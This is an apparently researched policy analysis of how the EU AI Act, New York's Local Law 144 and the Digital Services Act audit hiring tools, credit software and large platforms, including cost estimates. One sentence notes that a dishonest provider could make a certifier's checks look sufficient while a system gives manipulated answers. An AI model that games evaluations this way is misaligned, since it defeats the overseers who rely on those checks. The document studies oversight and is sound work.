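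If the provider had launched the same tool in November 2027, it could have avoided the whole procedure. The Act covers high-risk systems already on the market on 2 December 2027 only if their design later changes significantly. A provider may keep selling an unchanged version to new customers. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. Hiring software changes often, so this exemption may not protect most products for long, but it gives providers a reason to describe their updates as minor.

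### Which systems get an outside check

Among the stand-alone systems in Annex III, only biometric ones can go to a notified body for assessment. These include systems that identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive characteristics or try to recognise their emotions. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may instead assess the system itself. It must use a notified body if no suitable standards or Commission specifications exist, or if it hasn't fully applied those that exist. When the police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public supervisory authority replaces the notified body.

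The other main group is AI in products such as medical devices and gas appliances. If product law already requires an outside assessment, the AI requirements become part of it. The 2026 amendments make clear that adding high-risk AI to a product doesn't by itself oblige the manufacturer to use a notified body. Outside assessment of these products mainly protects people from injury, so it rarely matters for social and economic harms.

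Providers of hiring or credit systems can't volunteer for the official outside assessment, because Article 43(2) requires them to use internal control. The amendments added Annex XIV, which lists the specialities for which states may designate notified bodies. It covers biometrics and regulated products but not employment, education, credit or welfare. A provider can hire a private auditor, but that auditor can't issue a certificate under the Act.

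This undermines the reasoning in recital 125. The legislators limited outside assessment because certifiers lacked experience with these risks, but gave them no official way to gain that experience.

### What a notified body may see and do

Annex VII sets out the outside assessment. The provider applies to a notified body of its choice and declares that it hasn't made the same application to another. The body first assesses the quality management system and then the technical documentation. As Osborne Clarke's text shows, its access grows in stages:

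| Evidence | When the notified body can get it |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation | From the start, as part of the application |
| Training, validation and test data | Full access where relevant and necessary, if appropriate by remote connection |
| More evidence or tests from the provider | Whenever the body needs them for a proper assessment |
| Its own tests | When the provider's tests don't satisfy it |
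| The model, including its parameters | On a reasoned request, after other reasonable methods have proved insufficient |

The provisions in the third and fourth rows matter most because they let the body go beyond the provider's own evidence. Lam and colleagues' method relies mainly on that evidence. If the body isn't satisfied with the provider's tests, it has to run adequate tests itself where appropriate.

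A notified body would have to exhaust its other methods before examining the model. That order is reasonable for measuring discrimination, but less so for catching the kind of manipulated answers that Goyal and colleagues studied, because a dishonest provider could make the other methods look sufficient.

The biggest gap is in data about real people. The notified body can see the datasets the provider used in development, but Annex VII doesn't mention deployers' records.

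If the system passes, the body issues a certificate that lasts up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for regulated products. The provider can renew it after a reassessment. While the certificate is valid, the body carries out periodic audits, can enter the premises where the provider develops the system, and assesses any change that could affect compliance. It can suspend or withdraw the certificate. If the body refuses to issue a certificate, it must give detailed reasons, and if the fault lies in the training data, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

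The Act's rules on independence are stricter than California's. A notified body must be independent of the provider and of the provider's competitors, and may not do consultancy work that could compromise its judgement. It must also tell other notified bodies which certificates it has refused, which makes it harder for a rejected provider to get a certificate from another body.

But the provider still chooses and pays the body, and Gujarat's old system failed under the same arrangement. The amendments remove that choice for a small group of systems, those that need an outside assessment and either form part of a very large online platform or run on a general-purpose model from the same company. For these, the Commission entrusts the assessment to a notified body, and the provider pays. This is closer to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat, but it lacks the random assignment, the pooled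 fee and the routine re-checks.

Outside assessment can fail, as it did in Europe with breast implants made by PIP. In 2010 French regulators discovered that the company was filling them with industrial silicone, although a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality system. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that, under the rules of the time, notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, though they had to act on evidence that something was wrong. Annex VII of the AI Act gives notified bodies clearer powers to test, but it doesn't require surprise visits.

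### How the Commission could extend it

Article 43(6) lets the Commission apply Annex VII, "or parts thereof", to the other areas in Annex III, including hiring, credit and welfare. The Commission would do this by delegated act, without reopening the whole Act. A delegated act is a type of secondary law that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

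The Commission first has to consider how well internal control reduces risks and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. The effectiveness of internal control will be hard to assess because providers don't publish their self-assessments, and a low number of complaints could mean either that internal control works or that nobody has noticed its failures. To find out, authorities would have to re-examine a random sample of self-assessed systems, much as re-checks in Gujarat revealed what the auditors had missed.

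The Commission has this power for five years from August 2024, and the power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The first period will end only 20 months after the duties for hiring tools begin, so there will be little evidence by then.

The words "or parts thereof" allow a reform that would cost less than full certification. The Commission could, for instance, require a notified body to examine the data and repeat the bias tests for hiring and credit systems, while leaving the quality management system to the provider. It would also need to add those specialities to Annex XIV, which it can do by delegated act too.

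### What authorities can demand after launch

Under the Act, national market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that supervise products on sale, can get full access to the provider's documentation and development data where they need it. They can also obtain source code if the assessment requires it and tests based on the other material have proved insufficient.

An authority must evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If it finds a breach, it can order the provider to repair, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. Under Article 82, it can also order changes to a system that complies with the Act but still poses such a risk.

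Bodies that enforce equality law can ask the market surveillance authority for documents about a system. If the documents don't settle whether the system has infringed fundamental rights, they can ask the authority to organise a technical test, and the authority must involve them closely. For a hiring tool, this comes close to an independent audit, but it happens only if someone already suspects the tool of discrimination.

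The Commission's AI Office may appoint independent external experts and auditors to help monitor the systems it supervises, which include high-risk systems built into very large platforms and many that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Annex III includes systems for targeting job advertisements, so such an auditor could probably examine who sees job ads on Facebook. But the AI Office does not have to appoint one, and national authorities would normally supervise a hiring tool that a company builds on another company's model.

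Rejected applicants can complain to an authority. If they believe the decision harmed their fundamental rights, they can also ask the employer to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. The explanation might reveal a factual error in one person's case, but it wouldn't show whether the tool grades older people lower in general.

The Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months. An auditor examining a full year of hiring could therefore find that the provider had legally deleted the logs for half of it. A law requiring yearly audits would need to make providers keep logs for longer than a year and protect the personal data in them.

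### The two approaches side by side

The last column below describes a proposed audit with the features that the evidence so far supports. The comparison makes it look somewhat better than it is, because no provider has yet had a chance to find its loopholes.

| | Self-assessment of a hiring tool | Notified body under Annex VII | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The provider | A certifier that the provider normally chooses and pays | An auditor whom a regulator assigns and pays from a common fund |
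| Against what | The Act's requirements, with thresholds that the provider sets | The same requirements, as the certifier judges them | Specific criteria in law, plus time to look for other problems |
| When | Before launch and after a substantial modification | Before launch, periodically afterwards, and at renewal within four years | Before launch and regularly during use |
| With what access | Whatever the provider holds | Documents and development data, with the model as a last resort | Test access and complete decision records, including a sample of deployers' records |
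| Which harms | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | The same | Discrimination, and loss of money, work, credit or housing |
| What the public sees | The declaration, the instructions and a basic description | These and the certificate | The scope, results and opinion, without trade secrets |
| Medium-risk systems | No assessment | No assessment | A lighter audit |

The row on harms needs some qualification, because the Act does cover part of what this comparison calls economic harm. It requires systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, so a credit model that refused good applicants at random could fail, whereas the American AI Civil Rights Act would not have counted the refusals as harm. But the EU requirement concerns how often the model is wrong, and nobody has to estimate what the mistakes cost the people it refused. Providers also have to manage only the risks they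 can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, which excludes most effects on unemployment.

Some medium-risk systems must meet transparency rules, such as telling people they are talking to a machine, and the Commission encourages voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. The July 2026 amendments let providers of these systems use sensitive data to check for bias, under the same conditions as for high-risk systems, but don't require them to check.

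The Commission can't easily bring medium-risk systems under the stricter rules by itself. It may add a use to Annex III only if the use falls within an area already on the list and poses at least as much risk as the systems there. Medium-risk systems fail the risk condition almost by definition. Retail pricing is outside the listed areas, so covering it would probably need new legislation.

### The case for reform

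In November 2025 the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin published a paper in favour of more independent testing than the Act requires. Two of its authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing firm that could gain customers from such a reform. They may still be right, and professional testers know things about testing that legislators don't. But given their employer's interest, the proposal needs particular scrutiny on who would choose and pay the testers.

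In *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), David Hartmann and colleagues propose a different reform: access to data and models, and audits by people who have no contract with the provider. They distinguish checks on legal compliance from wider oversight by researchers and civil society. The Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a way to get platforms' internal data, but the AI Act gives them no equivalent for high-risk systems.

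Extending Annex VII to hiring tools would satisfy testing firms but do little to meet Hartmann and colleagues' demands, because a notified body normally works under contract to the provider. Certifiers would see confidential documents but mostly test against the Act's requirements, while researchers could investigate harms that no standard covers. A legislature could adopt both reforms, and the researchers' findings would help it judge how well the certifiers were working.

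National governments may be able to act sooner. Article 2(11) allows member states to adopt rules on employers' use of AI that protect workers better than the Act does. A country could perhaps use this to require audits of software that allocates shifts or sets pay. It is less clear whether the article covers job applicants, who don't yet work for the employer.

### The case for the present design

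The strongest argument for self-assessment is that harm to applicants is hard to find before launch. Nobody has yet lost a job because of the tool, and employers haven't chosen their settings. A notified body could submit matched CVs and find some faults, but a public authority that spent the same money after launch could study real decisions. It could also concentrate on suspicious systems instead of checking every product on the market.

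Self-assessment also leaves evidence. Without the Act, a provider might never write down which groups it tested or what gap between them it accepted. An authority can ask for the test reports under the Act, and a provider that never tested for bias has broken the law even if its tool turns out to be fair. The declaration names the company responsible, which can't shift the blame to a certifier. Providers can also launch sooner than if they needed outside certification, and small ones avoid a fee that could be large compared with their sales.

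This defence works only if authorities inspect enough systems and impose large enough fines. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on high-risk systems is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the European Parliament and Council have extended this rule to somewhat larger firms.

This example uses the invented provider from earlier, with the same figures in euros. Repairing a fault costs €200,000, searching for one costs €50,000, and there is a one-in-ten chance that a fault exists. The table shows how likely detection would have to be for a provider that cared only about the fine to act.

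| Fine | To repair a fault it knows about | To search for one it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| €15 million | Above 1.3% | Above 4.7% |
| €1.5 million | Above 13% | Above 47% |
| €60,000 | Even certain detection isn't enough | Even certain detection isn't enough |

At the full €15 million, inspecting a small share of providers might be enough to make searching for faults worthwhile for providers. But regulators rarely impose the maximum, and at a tenth of it they would have to catch nearly half of all faults to have the same effect. The last row shows the legal maximum fine for a small company with a turnover of €2 million. Such a company would have more to fear from an order to withdraw its only product. The table leaves out such orders, as well as any damages and harm to the company's reputation.

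An authority could improve these odds without certifying every system. If it examined a random tenth of self-assessed hiring tools each year and found 80% of their faults, it would have an 8% chance of detecting a given fault in the first year and about a 34% chance over five. The Act already gives authorities the documents and data for most of this work, but it doesn't set a minimum number of inspections, so a member state could comply and still examine hardly any hiring tools.

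## What compulsory audits have achieved in New York and under the EU Digital Services Act

New York City has required audits of hiring tools since July 2023, but a lack of inspections has weakened this law too. The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, which published their first reports in late 2024. Under both laws companies choose and pay their own auditors, so neither tests the arrangement that worked in Gujarat.

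### What New York requires

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that produces a score, classification or recommendation and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Employers and employment agencies may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year.

The law places no duty on providers, the companies that sell the tools. Groves (2024) reports in *Code & conduct*, a paper for the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, that an earlier draft of the law covered providers and that lobbying shifted the duty to employers. Another reason, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, is that a city can regulate employers on its territory but not software companies based elsewhere. Providers may still commission audits and share them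 with their customers.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors of tools that select people to calculate impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined, which makes 23 categories in the department's example. The law doesn't cover age or disability, so an audit could comply fully without testing for the age discrimination alleged in the Mobley case.

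If the tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can be misleading, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. The published ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 200, of whom 150 are men and 50 are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

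The auditor normally has to use records of real applicants, from one employer or several. An employer that already uses the tool can rely on an audit that pools several employers' records only if it contributed its own, but the rule doesn't set how many it must contribute. If there are too few real records, the auditor may use invented or specially collected "test data". The department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), forbids auditors to guess applicants' race or sex from other information, a method the Upstart monitor used.

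The employer must publish the results on its website, including the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios and the source of the data. It must also give applicants who live in the city ten business days' notice before using the tool. The notice has to explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio that a tool must meet. In the department's example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit", Asian women have an impact ratio of 0.33, and the law would not stop an employer from using that tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but the applicant or another agency would have to enforce them.

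### How employers decide that the law doesn't apply

Under the final rule, a tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement only if the employer does at least one of three things:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, such as a recruiter's opinion.

New York's law therefore doesn't require an audit if an employer gives a matching tool's grade and a recruiter's assessment equal weight, but it does if the employer gives the grade slightly more weight. Applicants have no way of knowing which weighting an employer uses. Canada's directive avoids this problem by covering any system that supports an administrative decision.

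Employers who decide they are exempt don't have to report or justify that decision. The rule also doesn't cover software that finds potential candidates and invites them to apply, so an audit would miss people the employer never approached.

### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University checked the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each, looking for the audits and notices as a job seeker might. Researchers then checked the students' findings.

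| Employers | Number | Published an audit | Published a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. Most companies in the sample had hired Cornell graduates, so the findings apply more to professional jobs than to warehouse or shop jobs. The students didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent privately to applicants.

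The study can't show that the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit broke the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, or might have put the audit in an obscure part of its website. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used these tools elsewhere but not for jobs in the city.

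Groves likewise found only about 20 published audits, and compares that number with the city's roughly 200,000 employers. The comparison probably exaggerates the failure, since many of them are small businesses that may not use any hiring software. But nobody outside the companies knows how many employers should have published an audit, which is a serious defect in a law that relies on publicity.

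A fairly simple remedy would be a law requiring every employer above a certain size to file a yearly statement listing its hiring software and explaining any exemption it claims. The regulator could then check a random sample of the explanations.

### What the published audits show

The 13 different audit reports in *Null Compliance* contained 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. A larger study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict this. It covered 44 reports published up to early November 2024. These contained 116 audits of particular tools and positions, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8.

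Most of this difference comes from what the two studies counted. If every audit contains 23 ratios and each ratio has an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits will have at least one low ratio. Real ratios within an audit aren't independent, but the calculation shows that low ratios can be rare while audits with at least one are common. Some low ratios will also be due to chance.

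The published ratios are probably better than the typical tool's. Several auditors told Groves about clients who had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it. Someone with experience at a hiring-software company said that "everybody is scared about putting anything out that's below point eight" because an applicant could use it in a lawsuit. *Null Compliance* describes an employer that removed a report with low ratios from its website.

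New York's penalties do little to discourage employers from keeping audit results secret. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single violation that lasted all year would cost at most $547,500. An employer could reasonably expect a discrimination lawsuit to cost more, and the risk of a fine was small, so employers with the worst results have the strongest reason not to publish them.

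Missing demographic data makes even the published results unreliable. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. They calculated how the results would change if all these applicants belonged to one group. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 80 women, and the sex of another 40 applicants is unknown. The published ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 1. If the other 40 were all women and the tool rejected them, it selected 40 of 120 women, and the ratio falls to 0.67.

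Under this extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios could have been below 0.8. Under a milder assumption, that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28%. These figures show only that the audits often can't rule out discrimination; they don't estimate how many tools discriminate.

About 16% of reports used test data, and some of that data was worse than having none. In at least one case, the auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random-number generator instead of the tool, so the test couldn't show how the tool performed. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

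Pooling data from different employers caused further confusion. Gerchick and colleagues found what appeared to be the same results in reports published by different employers, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were on. In 62% of audits, they also couldn't tell which jobs the tool was used for.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for appearing to merge data across employers and positions. Pooling can hide a disparity as well as create one. Suppose a tool selects half the men and a quarter of the women who apply for one job, and a quarter of the men and half the women who apply for another. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for each job, the pooled selection rates are equal, although in each job one sex is selected at half the rate of the other. US employment standards already consider the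 effect on each position, so there is a good case for requiring audits to do the same.

Companies nevertheless made large claims about these audits. One software company wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit apparently didn't state how many applicants were in each group. Another auditor graded tools pass or fail, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed one. This is fairly clear audit washing, which the law did nothing to prevent.

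### What the auditors said

The Ada Lovelace Institute and Data & Society, an American research organisation, interviewed auditors and other experts between June 2023 and January 2024. Their paper gives the number of interviewees as 17 in one place and 15 in another. Most worked for companies that offered the required audit, while others helped clients prepare for one or certified that it was done properly.

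The auditors' main complaint was about data. The bias calculation is simple, but many employers had never recorded applicants' race or sex, and some argued that this meant they couldn't be biased. One auditor had to be "aggressive" with a software company to get its records. Another described an employer that assumed half of its applicants were women because about half of the US population is. Some auditors inferred race and sex from names, although New York City prohibits this.

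Groves concludes that the law "resoundingly failed" to create a system of audits that made hiring fairer. But the law did give auditors a common test, and some told interviewers that it had led companies to adopt better practices for managing AI and data. One interviewee compared the law to the first pancake, which usually turns out badly but makes the later ones better. These interviewees earn money from audits, but they were critical enough of the law that their favourable opinions are worth taking seriously.

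### The state checks the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read their procedures, made test complaints and repeated the department's own checks.

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law. The department received very few complaints, which officials could easily have mistaken for a sign that employers were obeying the law.

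The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. These concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the publication of results. City officials had largely ignored their own investigation procedures and hadn't asked the city's technology office for help.

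Even the Comptroller's figure probably understates the problem. The 32 companies came from lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, which included only companies that had published something. The department hadn't looked for employers that used a tool and published nothing. *Null Compliance* says the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the department could do so and rarely did.

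The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, promising to route complaints properly, review audits more thoroughly, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them. It also wouldn't commit to fully investigating the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work at DCI Consulting Group, which conducted the audits in about a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

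WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of his early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) says the city's strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. These changes give Local Law 144 its best chance so far of being enforced effectively, although more staff won't close the exemption for tools that count for no more than another hiring criterion.

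The city may also have to revise its rule, because the rule takes its racial and sex categories from a federal workforce report that the EEOC voted in December 2026 to stop requiring. The department could solve this by listing the categories in the rule.

### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, each very large platform or search engine must pay an independent organisation to audit it at least once a year. The audit covers the Act's duties on matters such as illegal content, advertising and the recommender systems that choose what each user sees. Both the audit and the Act's rules on researcher access can cover who sees a job advertisement on a platform, but not hiring software.

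The Act gives auditors access to the relevant data and premises. In the 12 months before the audit, they must not have sold the platform other services related to the matters being audited, and their fee must not depend on the result. A platform can use the same auditor for up to ten years, compared with three in Gujarat.

Auditors give each obligation one of three grades: positive, positive with comments, or negative. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the audit must provide "a reasonable level of assurance", an accounting term for high confidence without certainty. An auditor who can't examine something must explain why in the report, according to Prighter's copy of the Act, *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

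The detailed rules also borrow accountants' method of deciding how much to test. *Addressing the regulatory gap* lists three risks that the auditor has to consider. Inherent risk is the chance of a breach if the platform took no precautions. Control risk is the chance that the platform's own checks miss the breach, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it too. In the usual accounting model, the auditor multiplies the three. If they are 50%, 20% and 10%, there is a 1% chance that a breach happens and nobody detects it. If the platform's checks miss 60% of breaches instead, the auditor has to do more testing to reduce detection risk to about 3% and keep the overall risk at 1%.

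This works reasonably well for questions such as whether the platform labels its advertisements. It is much harder to apply to discrimination in who sees job advertisements, because nobody has a good estimate of the inherent risk.

A platform whose audit opinion isn't positive must adopt an "audit implementation report" within a month of receiving the auditor's recommendations, setting out what it will do about them. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and describe any alternative measures. It must publish the audit and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit, although it can remove confidential information. Google (2025), for example, published an implementation report for the year to May 2025. This requirement forces a company to respond to criticism even if no regulator has intervened, and New York has no similar rule.

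### Two rounds of mostly negative opinions

The first round of DSA audits covered 19 platforms and search engines. Auditors assessed them against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that 18 of the 19 received a negative overall opinion, with Wikipedia the only exception.

The second round of audits, in late 2025, expanded to 23 services. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) reports negative opinions for 19 of them, a positive one for the adult site Stripchat, and a positive one with comments for Snapchat. The shopping site Temu and the adult site XNXX hadn't published their reports with the others. Staff of KPMG, which conducts these audits, wrote both articles.

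One failed obligation is enough for a negative overall opinion, so these results may be less alarming than they sound. A platform with a 98% chance of meeting each of 100 obligations would have only a 13% chance of meeting them all, if the chances were independent. A platform that published one document late therefore gets the same overall grade as one that ignored discrimination throughout its advertising system. To tell them apart, readers have to look at the grades for individual obligations and the auditor's reasons.

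The results are still evidence against the simple claim that paid auditors always please their clients. Unlike Gujarat's old auditors, the platforms' auditors found at least one failure almost everywhere. But they could have been strict about paperwork and lenient about problems that would be expensive to fix, and the overall opinions don't show whether they were.

Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* reports that KPMG, Deloitte and EY carried out almost all the first audits under the Act, and that many of these firms already had relationships with the platforms. FTI Consulting audited the social network X, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia. Holistic AI had also produced about a fifth of the New York reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

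### Who decides what counts as compliance

The Act's most important duties are also the hardest to audit. Each platform must assess the systemic risks its service creates and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them, but the Act doesn't specify how much discrimination may remain once a platform has taken such measures.

In the first round of DSA audits, platforms sometimes chose the benchmarks for vague legal requirements. The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) draws attention to these benchmarks. Suppose the law requires a platform to handle complaints about illegal content in a timely manner. If the platform defines this as seven days and meets that target 95% of the time, an honest auditor may give it a positive grade, even though the platform might have met a 24-hour target only 40% of the time.

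The DSA Observatory also rightly considers the disclosure of these benchmarks useful. A regulator or researcher who can see the seven-day target can argue that it is too slow. Without the audit, the platform might never have had to state a target. The case for disclosure is strongest if the benchmarks become stricter with each audit round, so the Commission should publish minimum benchmarks once it has seen what platforms propose.

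Many of the checks also concern procedures more than results. According to Tech Policy Press, EY examined Facebook's internal processes for preventing advertisers from targeting people by religion or ethnicity. That is a legitimate test of one legal duty, but Facebook's own system could still show a job advertisement mostly to one group even if the advertiser didn't target anyone by ethnicity. To detect this, an auditor would have to measure who sees the advertisements, as Imana, Shen and colleagues did for housing in the United States.

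Researchers have suggested more direct tests. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) examines how auditors could sample content and have lawyers assess it. Unlike a review of written policy, sampling can show how often a platform breaks its own rules. However, a sample of posts reveals little about people who never saw an advertisement or who left the platform.

In *Beyond Self-Reporting*, Zornetta (2026) studied the audit reports of 19 platforms and search engines because people often doubt whether platforms' self-reported data are reliable and complete. Platforms decide how to count their moderation decisions, complaints and errors, so an auditor who doesn't recount a sample may approve an inaccurate figure.

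### X changes its auditor

FTI Consulting was relatively critical of X. According to DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), some of FTI's unfavourable findings concerned obligations that the Commission was investigating at the time. X then replaced FTI with another firm, BDO, which the DSA Observatory says it did instead of working towards FTI's recommendations.

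In their joint statement *A diverse auditing ecosystem is needed to uncover algorithmic risks*, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics, which both investigate platforms, warned about this before the audits began. They argued that auditors might cater to their clients to keep valuable contracts, and they doubted that large accounting firms had enough human rights expertise. Both groups have an interest in the question because they conduct uninvited audits and asked for funding for non-profit auditors, but the X case supports their concern.

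X may have changed auditors for an ordinary reason, such as price, and BDO may be just as strict. But every other audit firm could see that a critical auditor had lost a client. The Act could prevent this by requiring the Commission's approval before a platform dismisses an auditor that has given it a negative opinion, though assigning auditors at random would be better.

It is unclear how much regulators use the reports. The Commission fined X in December 2025, but the investigation began in December 2023, almost a year before the first audits appeared. The audits therefore can't have prompted it, though they may have supplied evidence later. KPMG says supervisors continue to focus on systemic risks, which is where the audits are weakest.

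The reports are useful even if the Commission rarely relies on them. A company's lawyers and engineers learn which obligations an outside auditor thinks it has failed to meet, and journalists can check the company's published response a year later. Snapchat's audit opinion went from negative in the first round to positive with comments in the second, which suggests that at least some failures get fixed.

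### How the two regimes compare

| | New York's Local Law 144 | Article 37 of the Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must have an audit | Employers and employment agencies that use a covered hiring tool | Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly EU users |
| What the auditor examines | Selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | Compliance with each of the Act's duties |
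| Verdict | None required | Positive, positive with comments, or negative |
| What becomes public | A summary on the employer's website | The audit and the platform's answer, with some redactions |
| Duty after a bad result | None under this law | Answer the recommendations and justify any refusal |
| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide yearly turnover |

The Digital Services Act's biggest advantage is that the Commission publicly names the companies that need an audit, so a missing report is obvious. Hiring tools are too numerous to name one by one, but requiring employers to list the tools they use in a public register could make missing audits similarly obvious.

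New York's audits have the advantage of measuring something specific. Readers can see that a tool selected 44% of one group and 52% of another, and can disagree with the company about whether the gap matters. Readers of an EU platform audit may learn only that the platform met a benchmark it had chosen. A good law would require New York's numbers and, like the EU's, name the companies and make them respond to the audit.

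Both laws could also make audits more accessible. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding and copying the New York audits, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers recommend that companies send every audit to the regulator, which would keep a permanent public collection in a standard, machine-readable format. For platform audits, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics want the Commission to check redactions more strictly and let approved researchers see the full reports.

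Acting on an audit's results matters more than publishing them, because most job applicants will never read an audit. Groves recommends that regulators be able to keep a tool off the market if it fails a specified test, and remove it if it fails later. That would be a large change in New York, where Local Law 144 allows an employer to publish the same very poor impact ratio every year.

### Whether harm fell

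Neither regime can show whether people suffered less discrimination or lost less money. New York's employers didn't have to publish any impact ratios from before July 2023, so there is no baseline. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 updates for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of the updates seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier reports. Without version numbers, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the tool had changed.

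Because employers can choose not to publish, trends in the published ratios are almost meaningless. Suppose three employers publish ratios of 0.70, 0.90 and 0.95 in the first year, for an average of 0.85. If the first removes its report and nothing else changes, the average rises to about 0.93 even though the tools are no fairer than before.

The platform audits are limited in a different way, because they grade compliance with legal duties. A platform could improve its grade by documenting its risk assessment better while the same people continue to miss out on job advertisements. It could also reduce discrimination considerably and still get a negative opinion for an unrelated failure. *Auditing Recommender Systems* notes that the Act requires platforms to keep the documents behind their risk assessments for at least three years. Researchers could use these documents to look for changes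 in outcomes if the platforms had measured them.

New York may get a second chance to measure its law's effect. Before its first serious investigations, the department could send matched applications to a random sample of large employers in the city and to similar employers in nearby New Jersey, where the law doesn't apply. It could then repeat the test a year later. If the gaps between groups had narrowed only in New York, that would be the first good evidence that compulsory audits make hiring fairer when a regulator enforces them.

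## What audits cost and whether there are enough auditors

The Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of about two dozen services, which a few large audit firms can manage. An audit requirement for providers of hiring, credit and pricing software would cover thousands of products, many from small companies. Opponents say it would cost too much, delay products and require more auditors than exist.

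### The Commission's forecast

Estimates of audit costs usually start from the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), which accompanied the first draft of the AI Act. Its figures are forecasts made before anyone had to comply. It multiplies the estimated hours each requirement would take an average firm by the average wage in the information and communication sector, and assumes that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop.

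| Requirement | Forecast cost per system |
|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 |
| Information for users | €3,627 |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 |
| Human oversight | €7,764 |

The Commission counted only the first three as new costs for a typical provider, a total of €10,780. It reasoned that companies already make sure their products work, and that deployers bear most of the cost of human oversight. It then subtracted about a third for things companies would do without a law, which left €6,000–7,000, or about 4% of the system's cost.

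Outside assessment would add to these costs. The European Commission expected a notified body to review one system's documents in one to two and a half days, for €3,000–7,500. Auditing the provider's quality management system would cost another €1,000–2,000 a day, and a shorter audit would follow every year.

Those are prices for reading documents. The same assessment puts security certification of a digital product at €25,000–35,000 in France and an average of €40,000 in the Netherlands. These figures are probably a better guide to the price of an audit that includes testing the product. An audit that also samples employers' records could cost more.

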